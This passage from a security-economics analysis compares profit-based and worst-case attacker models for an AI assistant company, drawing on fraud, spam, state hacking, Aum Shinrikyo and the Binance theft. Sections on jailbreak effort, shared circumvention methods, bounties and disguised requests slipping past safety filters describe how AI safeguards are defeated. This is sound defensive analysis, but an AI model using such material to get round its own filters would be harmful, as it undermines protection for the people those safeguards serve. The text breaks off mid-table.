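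Their analysis also shows why the missing figure matters. If attacking the shared model costs the same however many firms use it, each additional firm makes the attack more attractive. For example, an attack that costs $1 million and yields $20,000 per firm loses money against 10 firms but makes a $1 million profit against 100. The number of firms therefore affects both the chance of an attack and the harm it would do. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as the main open problem, so their work is useful for seeing which quantities interact, but not for predicting how often attacks will happen.

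The AI assistant company could measure part of the attackers' response itself with the randomised identity check suggested earlier, as long as it didn't mistake attackers moving elsewhere for a fall in the total number of attempts.

### When to make a new estimate

Some AI companies have used attackers' costs to set thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Magic, which develops coding models, set its threshold for cyber risk at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks, but later dropped it.

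It is better to record the attack's break-even point and scarcest input beside each estimate, and to recalculate when a change in costs, success rates or income could make the attack profitable or relieve the shortage. Recalculating whenever costs change by a fixed multiple is less reliable, because a fall of a fifth can make an attack profitable if it was already close to breaking even, while a tenfold fall in the price of a plentiful input may change very little.

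New capabilities are another reason to update risk estimates, and any estimate that still relies on benchmark scores from 2025 is out of date. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, an AI that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their risk model because the best score was about 93%, too high to distinguish between new AI models. They also report that no AI model released before 2026 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

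Police action should also prompt a new estimate, which won't necessarily be lower. After the police disrupted LockBit in 2024, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. Between such events, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in who fraud operations hire. If the scam gang stops recruiting people to write messages and starts recruiting people to open bank accounts, the company learns that bank accounts are now the scarce input.

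## Deciding where to keep assuming the worst-case attacker

Every estimate based on profit assumes that attackers stop when an attack is no longer profitable. People who want to kill, steal secrets or gain power may continue at a loss. The analyst needs a technical attacker model for these people. Sometimes this should be the strongest such model, the worst-case attacker, who finds and uses the most damaging attack within stated limits.

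Defenders often cannot tell which kind of attacker they face. A pharmacology student, a crime novelist and a would-be poisoner pay the same subscription for an AI assistant and may ask it the same question about toxins.

Costs can also fall faster than analysts revise their estimates. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if an analyst reviews a threat model every two years, the computing an attacker needs to train a model of given ability falls to an eighth between reviews. If computing were the attack's only cost, an attack that cost $800,000 at one review would cost $100,000 at the next.

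How much these doubts matter depends on the harm from one success. Let $w$ be the chance that the economic description of the attacker is wrong, $\Delta p$ the amount by which a worst-case defence would then lower the yearly chance of a successful attack, $H$ the harm, and $K$ the extra yearly cost of that defence. The worst-case defence is worth buying when

$$w\,\Delta p\,H > K$$

Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a group weighs cost against gain and will leave the company alone, and $\Delta p$ is 10 percentage points. The remaining 5% of doubt justifies spending $5,000 a year if a successful attack would do $1 million of harm, and $50 million a year if it would do $10 billion of harm.

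### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a terrorist organisation with plenty of money and no prospect of profit from its attacks. It raised funds from members' donations and from businesses, including computer shops. By a common estimate, it spent about $30 million on chemical weapons, including a factory meant to produce the nerve agent sarin by the tonne.

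Aum tried biological weapons first. Its members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin, and in 1993 they released anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute against the group, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains, apparently to disrupt a police raid they were expecting. Fourteen people died, one of them 25 years later, and thousands were injured.

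In the profit formula, $F$ is $30 million and $G$ is zero, so an economic model that counts only money would have ruled out the programme. Aum also did not find the cheapest way to kill. It spent about $1.4 million for each of the 22 deaths, whereas a man with petrol killed 36 people at an animation studio in Kyoto in 2019.

A worst-case attacker would also have been a poor description of Aum, because its weapons were much less deadly than they could have been. The sarin it used on the subway was impure and hastily made. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* and concluded that the group found chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones. Aum had money and intent but lacked skill, which an AI model might supply. So for a group like this, the analyst should drop the profit test but still set realistic limits on ability.

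AI developers' safety frameworks take roughly this approach. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly set one threshold for help to people with an undergraduate science degree and a higher one for help to moderately resourced state programmes. None of these thresholds depends on what the attacker would earn.

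Describing people by their training is a sensible way to decide what help a model should withhold. But we can't use it to estimate the number of attackers when calculating risk, because millions of people have science degrees and hardly any of them want to commit mass murder.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy also described the thieves that its protections for model weights should stop. These included criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically.

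### States and their budgets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five levels of "operational capacity" to help AI companies describe such thieves. Each level is an upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
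| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

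The levels apply to operations, so one group can appear at several. For instance, a capable gang that attacks at random operates at OC2. Insiders are in OC3 despite having much less money, because they already have access. Aum's spending on chemical weapons was about 30 times the OC3 budget, which suggests that a rich terrorist group could exceed its usual level.

An analyst who values model weights by their training cost will badly underestimate a state's interest in stealing them. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. No thief who valued the weights at that amount would spend $1 billion to steal them, but a government might if it thought the model would give it a military advantage or deny one to a rival.

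The price of an attack is also misleading, because attackers can reuse their tools. RAND points out that states routinely develop exploits and use them many times. If a working exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000, a state that already owns it pays only the marginal cost of using it again, which may be trivial. An analyst who looked only at the price might wrongly conclude that only a few targets are worth attacking.

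Past behaviour is a less reliable guide to states than to web criminals. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An AI company with no record of such an attack therefore has only weak evidence that no state has tried one. The experts also agreed much less about the capabilities of attackers at OC4 and OC5 than about those of attackers at lower levels.

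States still ration their efforts. The most capable can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost over $1 billion if each used its full budget, but only a handful at OC5. RAND allowed for this by asking experts both whether an attack was possible and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. The company therefore has to estimate how high a priority it is for a foreign government.

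A company can reasonably assume a different attacker for each asset, and assuming an OC5 attacker everywhere would be impractical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels to protecting research ideas. At the top two levels they expect isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which a company might be unable to arrange without government help. They allow that a company might defend its weights against OC4 and its research ideas only against OC2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

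### The Binance theft

Some states steal for money. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (ABC News, 2026) calls it the biggest such theft in history. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, but North Korea rejected the accusation. US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

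The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack, which took months. In June an employee downloaded a tampered tool, and Binance later replaced the employee's device and changed the credentials. In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview that included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets, the software that holds its customers' cryptocurrency. Nine days later they emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes.

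Persistence probably made financial sense here, even though attackers who keep returning to one victim may seem indifferent to cost. Binance says it stopped 57 other threats with suspected links to North Korea in 2026, and that it had about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen. If each threat was a separate attempt and the thieves could keep everything else, they could have spent about $59 million per attempt and broken even. That is nearly six times the OC4 budget. The 57 threats were probably not all comparable, but the prize was large enough to pay for a state-level attack many times over.

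North Korea's hacking also looks profitable over a longer period. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber operations, or at most $4.8 billion over six years. North Korea would have recovered the full $4.8 billion if it kept 37% of what it took.

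North Korea may well keep less than half of what it steals, because converting the funds to cash is expensive. A researcher who tracks TraderTraitor told Greig that the group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If they paid 30 cents on the dollar, North Korea would earn $1.9 billion from a theft of this size. If the authorities froze the money after the sale, the loss would fall on the launderers rather than North Korea, and they would presumably offer less next time.

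The authorities have tried to make that risk real. By mid-November, governments and companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, of which the FBI had seized $1.2 billion, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). In *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced steps to have over $1.1 billion permanently forfeited.

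An exchange facing this group needs both kinds of model. The economic one explains why the group chose Binance and how freezing money might discourage it. To decide whether a defence would hold, the exchange has to assume a patient attacker with the skills and budget of a state. The same goes for an AI company, because a government that sends these hackers to steal cryptocurrency this year could send them to steal the company's AI model weights the next.

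### Budgets without profit

Defenders of the economic approach can reply that every attacker has a budget and has to choose among methods, so raising the cost of an attack helps even where profit is irrelevant. Suppose a terrorist group has $M$ to spend, each attempt costs $c$, and each succeeds with probability $s$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-s)^{M/c}$$

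with $M/c$ rounded down to a whole number. A group with $1 million, attempts that cost $200,000 and a 10% success rate can try five times, and has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. If a defence raises the cost to $500,000, the group can try only twice and the chance falls to 19%.

The reply is right about this group, but the terrorists will keep trying until they can't afford another attempt, whereas a thief stops at the break-even point. And a 19% chance of mass murder is still intolerable, even though a bank could accept a 19% chance of losing some money.

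The argument barely applies to a state. With $1 billion, a state could afford 20 attempts at $50 million each and would have an 88% chance of at least one success. This overstates the danger, because the defender would learn something from the failures, but only an enormous increase in cost would have much effect. Cost matters even less for an employee who can already copy the weights.

Aum's record partly supports the reply. The group moved to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed, so it did respond to what worked. But it passed over much cheaper ways to kill, perhaps because its leader was fascinated by exotic weapons. An analyst can use cost to judge what such a group can do and how often, but predicting which method it will prefer is much harder.

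### Learning from past attacks

Defenders can sometimes watch what attackers do instead of guessing their motives. Barth and colleagues, whose worst-case assumptions came up at the start, worked out how well this approach can protect a defender.

Barth and colleagues describe a system as a map of steps an attacker can take, such as from a stolen password to a support account and from there to the customer database. The defender divides a budget $B$ among the steps, and every dollar spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. In their method, the defender starts with no defences and, after each attack, shifts money towards the steps the attacker used, favouring those that are easier to defend.

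They compare the result with the best fixed defence, which someone with complete knowledge of the system and the attacker's rewards could have chosen in advance. After $T$ attacks, the attacker's average profit per attack is higher than it would have been against that ideal defence by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of steps on the map and $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is an average of how easy they are to defend. Both terms shrink towards zero as attacks accumulate, whichever attacks the attacker chooses.

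For a budget of $1 million and 20 steps, with the average set to 1, the limit works out as follows:

| Attacks so far | Most the attacker can gain per attack from the defender's ignorance |
|---|---|
| 10 | $787,000 |
| 100 | $162,000 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 |

Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return on each dollar spent. With the same 20 steps and one way in, their formula guarantees a return within 10% of the ideal after about 31,000 attacks. Learning could be quicker in practice, since that is only the point where the guarantee begins.

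A defender who learns from attacks can even beat one who plans ahead with the wrong idea of what attackers want. Suppose a company has 20 equally exposed databases and only one is worth stealing. If the company doesn't know which, it will probably protect them all equally, and the attacker's return will be 20 times as high as it would be against a company that knew. But the company would soon learn from the attacks which database is valuable.

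The guarantee holds only if the defender survives each attack, can move the budget freely, and can see afterwards how the attacker got in. The AI assistant company meets these conditions for card fraud, where it gets thousands of attempts, loses a little each time, and can reassign its reviewers within days.

All three fail when a state steals model weights. The company can't get the weights back, secure buildings and staff vetting take years to set up, and RAND notes that most attacks by such groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Barth and colleagues say their approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round in which to apply the lesson.

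### Proofs against attackers who count the cost

Cryptographers have compromised differently, by including the attacker's incentives in the proof of security. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) models security as a game in which a designer publishes a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) and an attacker then chooses the most profitable way to break it. The attacker pays for each participant they corrupt. A protocol is secure in this sense if attacking it is never more profitable than leaving it alone.

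For example, ten hospitals want to count how many of their patients had a side effect without showing one another their records. Let $n$ be the number of participants, $\gamma_p$ what the attacker gains by learning private data, and $\gamma_\$$ the cost of corrupting one participant. If the attacker must choose whom to corrupt in advance, a secure protocol exists for any such calculation when

$$\gamma_p < \frac{n}{2}\,\gamma_\$$$

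The protocol keeps the records private as long as most hospitals are honest, and it gives the right answer no matter how many are corrupt. The attacker has to corrupt at least five hospitals to learn anything. At $100,000 each, that costs $500,000, so records worth $400,000 are safe.

If the records and the ability to falsify the answer are each worth more than $500,000 to the attacker, then for some calculations no protocol is secure in this sense, and the designer can only make the attack less profitable. For two participants, Garay and colleagues give a protocol that chooses at random who learns the answer first, so an attacker who has corrupted one of them gains an advantage only half the time. If the records are worth $400,000, falsifying the answer is worth $600,000, and corrupting a participant costs $100,000, the attacker's expected profit is at most $100,000, and for some calculations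 no other protocol can lower that limit.

Some guarantees that are impossible against a worst-case attacker are possible against one with known incentives. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues studied how a group can reach agreement when some of its members may lie. When facing a worst-case attacker, the group can't tolerate half or more of its members being corrupt, but it sometimes can if the attacker has certain known goals. In *But Why Does It Work?*, Badertscher, Garay and colleagues later applied rational protocol design to Bitcoin, where earlier security proofs had required honest participants to hold most of the computing power.

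Most of the 2013 results require only an upper limit on what the attacker could gain, which is much easier to supply than an exact figure. If the limit is wrong, the economic part of the proof fails. A spy agency that values the hospital records at $5 million would pay to corrupt five hospitals. But the agency would still learn nothing by corrupting four, because the protocol's protection against up to four corruptions doesn't depend on the attacker's motive.

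An AI company could use this structure by requiring five of ten employees to approve each request to copy its weights. Four corrupt employees could not approve a copy, whether they wanted money or revenge. If each employee would betray the company for $1 million, an outsider would have to pay $5 million to bribe five of them, which would deter many thieves but few governments.

### Choosing a model for each threat

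For each threat, the AI assistant company should ask whether it could survive a successful attack, whether it has evidence that the attackers respond to cost, and whether it would notice an attack in time to learn from it. Where it assumes the worst case, it should also name the strongest attacker it intends to stop, such as OC3 or OC4.

| Threat | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards and resold accounts | Economic | Attempts are frequent, each loss is small, and the company can test how fraudsters respond |
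| Rival that buys answers to train its own model | Economic | The rival compares copying with doing its own research |
| Mass scams written with the assistant | Economic | Gangs need income, and their scarce inputs limit the harm |
| State-backed thieves who want money | Both | Profit explains whom they attack, but their skill and patience are a state's |
| Theft of customers' conversations | Both | Criminals want to sell them in bulk, while a government may want one person's at any price |
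| Employee with access to the weights | Worst case | The theft costs the employee little, and the motive may be revenge |
| Theft of weights by a state | Worst case, up to a stated level | One success is irreversible, and the company may never see the attempts |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Worst case for motive, realistic limits on skill | The attackers need no profit, and one success could kill thousands |
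| New group with no record | Worst case if a success would be catastrophic, otherwise economic | The company can afford to learn from small losses only |

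## Choosing defences by their effect on the attacker's profit

A defence can work against attackers who weigh cost against gain without making an attack impossible, as long as it makes the attack less profitable than whatever else they could do. A filter that stops 99% of scam messages may achieve little if the remaining 1% still earns enough to cover the cost of sending them all. Making a gang wait an extra week to get paid may ruin it, even if no filter could stop it.

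### Five levers

The profit formula shows where a defender can push. Suppose a gang uses stolen cards to open accounts with the AI assistant company and sells access to them. It makes 1,000 attempts a month at $3 each, and half succeed. Each account sells for $20, and cash-out costs $2. The gang also pays $2,000 a month to keep its software working, expects to lose $500 to punishment, and could earn $1,500 some other way. Its profit beyond that alternative is

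$$1{,}000 \times \big[0.5 \times (\$20-\$2) - \$3\big] - \$4{,}000 = \$2{,}000$$

Any of five changes would turn this into a loss of $500:

| Lever | Example | Change in the gang's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the fixed cost | Alter the sign-up process often, so that the gang has to rewrite its software | Software: $2,000 to $4,500 a month |
| Raise the marginal cost | Ask for a phone number, which the gang has to buy | Attempt: $3 to $5.50 |
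| Cut the revenue | Limit how much a new account can use | Sale: $20 to $15 |
| Block cash-out | Persuade payment firms to drop the gang | Cash-out: $2 to $7 per sale |
| Raise the chance of punishment | Sue, or help the police | Expected loss: $500 to $3,000 |

The defences stop being equivalent when the gang makes more attempts. If it made 10,000 attempts with the same overheads, it would earn $56,000 without any new defence. The higher software cost would reduce that by only 4%, but the phone numbers would reduce it by 45%. Raising the fixed cost is therefore a weak defence against a mass attacker, who can spread it over many attempts. To make the attack unprofitable at any scale, the company would have to raise the cost of each attempt to $9, the average revenue per attempt.

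### Spam and its few sales

Email spam is the best-documented case, because researchers have followed it from the first message to the final payment. In spring 2008, computer scientists gained control of a small part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in its messages so people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website.

Over 26 days, the monitored computers tried to send about 348 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million, 10,522 people visited the copied site, and 28 tried to buy something. The site took no money, but the orders would have totalled $2,731.88.

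At the time, hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages, or nearly $28,000 for this campaign. A spammer who kept half the revenue would have received $1,366, and would have needed a price of about $4 per million to break even. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. They estimated that the whole network might bring in $3.5 million a year, but that figure is based on only 28 orders and could easily be far off.

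Such a thin margin suggests that spammers were vulnerable to higher costs. But filters alone don't raise costs much for people who own the network, since they can make up for blocked messages by sending more.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for something the spammers would find harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the companies behind the advertised shops, and placed orders to see which banks took the money. They judge a defence by the cost of replacing what the spammer loses, plus the revenue lost in the meantime:

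$$\text{damage} = R + t\,v$$

where $R$ is the replacement cost, $t$ is the number of days the replacement takes and $v$ is the revenue lost each day.

| What the defender takes away | Replacement cost | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Web hosting | From about $30 a month | Available on demand |
| Bank account for card payments | Setup fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | At least five days, often weeks |

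Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A single Russian registrar was responsible for almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a shop that lost a domain could quickly buy another elsewhere. Few banks would knowingly accept these shops, and replacing one that did was slow.

A shop that takes $10,000 a day loses about $420 in sales during an hour without a domain name, and $50,000 during five days without a bank. Payment providers that accept risky shops commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demand refunds, so this shop would have another $90,000 to $180,000 at stake if its bank closed the account.

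### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Companies whose products the shops counterfeited soon tried this. They bought goods from the shops, found out which bank had taken the payment, and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales organisations, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software, and 429 went through.

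In all but a handful of cases, the shop stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. A complainant who spent a few tens of dollars on a test purchase could cost the seller far more. But most sellers found another bank:

| What happened after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next purchase went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
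| Next purchase went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row shows almost no difference because it combines two opposite results. For software, purchases ended after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints (38%), compared with 18% of the others. For pharmaceuticals, they ended after 4 of 32 (13%), also compared with 18%. These numbers are small, and some sellers were refusing orders they suspected were test purchases, so a failed order doesn't always mean the seller had no bank.

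The better evidence that software sellers were in trouble comes from the sellers themselves. In late November 2011, one organisation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a participant in a Russian-speaking forum reported that all the programs selling software had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a major software maker, which had complained about every seller and pursued each new account, so that even banks specialising in risky customers had no reason to take the sellers on. Complaints about the pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies had more money to adapt with.

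Cutting off payments also seems to have worked against services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that the tactic could limit the services' operators and make accepting payments riskier.

Whether cutting off an attacker's banking would work in other cases depends on how willing the payer is to use another payment method. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing their banks, but failed because shoppers who find payment inconvenient can go elsewhere. A ransomware victim who needs files back will take the trouble to buy cryptocurrency.

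### Raising costs at an AI company

An AI company can reduce the profits of people who misuse its models in the same ways. Identity checks raise the cost of opening an account, rate limits reduce each account's value, and bans destroy accounts the attacker has already paid for. Evidence from Google (2015) suggests that restricting the supply of accounts can work. The company studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk, acted against the services they relied on, and reported that Google accounts became 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

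An increase of that size would affect some attackers much more than others. If an account costs a fraudster $5 and resells for $6, a 40% increase in cost wipes out the profit. A rival that buys answers to train its own model has much more to gain. In the earlier example, copying 13 million answers was worth $17.35 million before any punishment. If the company limited each account to 1,000 answers, the rival would need 13,000 accounts, and each would have to cost over $1,300 to make copying unprofitable. Against that rival, the company would do better to detect groups of accounts that work together.

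Bans also change the sums for someone who tries to get a forbidden request past a safety filter. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, study attacks on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and include a penalty for failure in the break-even success rate, which becomes

$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

where $O$ is the cost of an attempt, $R_+$ is the reward for success and $R_-$ is the penalty for failure. If an attempt costs $1, success is worth $51 and failure costs nothing, the attacker breaks even by succeeding about once in 51 attempts. If each failure also costs the attacker a $49 account, they have to succeed half the time.

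### Measuring a safeguard by the work needed to defeat it

A company can measure how much work its safeguards create for attackers by hiring experts to get past them and recording how long they take. For certain kinds of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours.

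Suppose a defence makes ten minutes of work take 40 times as long, or six hours and 40 minutes. At $200 an hour, the cost rises from $33 to $1,333. That would deter someone who wants help with a $500 fraud and has to find the method alone. It would do little to deter a well-funded group, or someone who will accept any cost.

The measurement also covers only the fixed cost of finding a working method. Once someone shares the method, the next person pays almost nothing to use it. If 1,000 people use the method that cost $1,333 to find, the cost is $1.33 per person. An improvement in safeguards that looks large when measured in expert hours may therefore have little effect on mass misuse.

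To keep attackers' costs high, the company has to make shared methods stop working sooner or make each use expensive. If an account costs $20 and lasts an average of four attempts before it is detected, each attempt costs $5, however many people share the method. The company should therefore record how many hours a method takes to find, how long it keeps working after it is published, and how many accounts people lose by using it.

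A bounty can help estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get past an AI system's safeguards. If a company offers $20,000 for a general way past them and many capable people try without success, finding one is probably expensive. An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence if few people heard about the offer or if a method is worth more to criminals.

### Where the attackers go

Many spam sellers adapted to the pressure. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacies' card transactions carried the correct code for pharmaceuticals. After Visa tightened its rules, sellers began to disguise drug sales as purchases from businesses such as grocery shops, and by mid-2012 nearly 70% of the transactions had the wrong code. Two software sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, while continuing to sell everyone else's. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs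 with generic versions, hoping that the brand owners would then have no grounds for complaint.

A defence can still be useful if it only displaces attackers. Miscoding put the sellers at risk of large penalties, and customers who wanted Viagra might not recognise the name sildenafil citrate. The analyst has to compare what attackers earn before and after they move.

For the AI assistant company, the comparison depends on who suffers the harm. If card fraudsters move to another provider, the company's losses fall even though total fraud may not. If the scam gang moves, its victims are no better off unless the new model is less useful to the gang. In the earlier example, the gang collected two payments a day without the assistant and five with it. If another model would let it collect four, banning the gang from the assistant prevents one payment a day, not three. The gang might also switch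 to a model that anyone can download and run, where the company's bans and rate limits have no effect.

### The price honest users pay

Most people who face an identity check are honest, and some of them will leave. When one illegal pharmacy organisation began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, an advertiser who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. People buying drugs from an illegal website have unusual reasons to hide their identity, so an ordinary business should expect a smaller loss, but even a small loss can outweigh the benefit of the check.

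Suppose the assistant company gets a million honest sign-ups and 1,000 fraudulent ones, each of which would cost it $50. Checking every sign-up stops 80% of the fraudsters and saves $40,000. If the check makes 1% of honest customers give up, and each would have brought in $20, the company loses $200,000. It could instead check only the riskiest 2% of sign-ups. If these include 750 of the fraudsters and about 20,000 honest people, then at the same rates the company saves $30,000 and loses $4,000.

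Protecting a classifier involves a similar trade-off, because training it to resist manipulated inputs usually makes it less accurate on normal ones. In an example that Samsinger and colleagues take from image recognition, such training reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The unprotected classifier gave more correct answers overall as long as fewer than about 17% of the pictures were manipulated. If both versions cost the same to run, the break-even share of manipulated inputs is

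$$\rho^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy lost on normal inputs and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the accuracy gained on manipulated ones.

For example, the assistant company's filter might classify 98% of normal requests correctly but only 20% of disguised ones, while a hardened version classifies 95% and 60% correctly. The two filters are equally accurate overall when $3/(3+40)$, or about 7%, of requests are disguised, so the company should keep the ordinary filter if the share is lower. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler rule. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, before counting the cost of training it.

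Both calculations give every mistake the same weight. If missing one disguised request did 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an honest one, the filter's break-even share would fall from 7% to less than 0.1%. For help with mass-casualty weapons, the ratio could be so large that the company should accept the lost accuracy almost regardless of how rare the attackers are.

Attackers also respond to the company's choice. Suppose they need to succeed half the time to break even, as in the example with the $49 accounts. Disguised requests get past the ordinary filter 80% of the time and the hardened one 40% of the time, so attackers give up if the company always uses the hardened filter. With no attackers left, the company is tempted to return to the ordinary filter, which is more accurate, but the attackers return if it does.

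In the stable outcome of the paper's game, the company randomly assigns a quarter of requests to the ordinary filter and the rest to the hardened one, which holds the attackers' success rate at 50%. Disguised requests settle at 7% of the total, provided attackers can send at least that many. A real company can't tune its filters this precisely, but it can keep using the hardened one when attacks fall.

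### Defences that give attackers more to undermine

A stronger defence can also increase the attacker's return on investment. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks more powerful whatever the defender does. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade detection. The second benefit is worth nothing if there is no defence to evade, and it grows as the defender invests more. In the model, the chance of a breach is

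$$q = \frac{q_0 h}{q_0 h+(1-q_0)(1+\delta d s)}$$

where $q_0$ is the chance when neither side uses AI, $h$ is how much AI strengthens the attack, $d$ is the defender's investment, $\delta$ is how effective that investment is, and $s$ measures how much useful information the defender has.

Suppose $q_0$ is 50%, $s$ is 1, and a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker. For $10,000, the attacker can adopt an AI tool that raises $h$ from 1 to 1.2 and lowers $\delta$ from 1 to 0.5.

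| Defender's investment $d$ | Chance of a breach without the tool | Chance with the tool | What the tool adds for the attacker | Actual chance, given the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | $4,500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 49% | $9,000 | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | $11,100 | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | $12,500 | 38% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% | $8,300 | 8% |

When the defender raises its investment from 0.5 to 1, the tool becomes worth buying for the attacker, and the chance of a breach rises from 40% to 44%. If the defender invests much more, breaches become so unlikely that the tool no longer pays for itself. A defender who tests only a small improvement could therefore wrongly conclude that the defence doesn't work.

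Bono regards this threshold as mostly historical, because adopting AI now costs attackers almost nothing. But the amount they invest in AI can follow the same pattern, first rising and then falling as the defence gets stronger. The paper has no data on real attackers, so a company can't use it to work out where the turning point is.

The paper's main recommendation is to combine information from different parts of a system. If a defender's analysts divide their attention among ten points of attack without connecting what they see, the attacker's initial advantage is ten times what it would be with one point. If they can use half of what they learn at each point to protect the others, the advantage is only 1.8 times the single-point level, and with full sharing the extra points make no difference. For the assistant company, this means examining sign-ups, payments and requests together, since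 a stolen card and a burst of similar questions may each look harmless alone.

Sharing information between companies could help in the same way, but each company would bear the cost while others got much of the benefit. Bono argues that companies therefore share too little and spend too much on private defences that mainly send attackers to somebody else. Bono bases this part of the argument on economic reasoning from the model but does not derive it as a result.

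### Signs that a defence is working

The number of accounts banned or attempts blocked is a poor measure of success. It can rise because the defence has improved, because attackers are trying harder, or because bans cost them so little that they keep coming back. It is more useful to look for changes in the attackers' costs and income:

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
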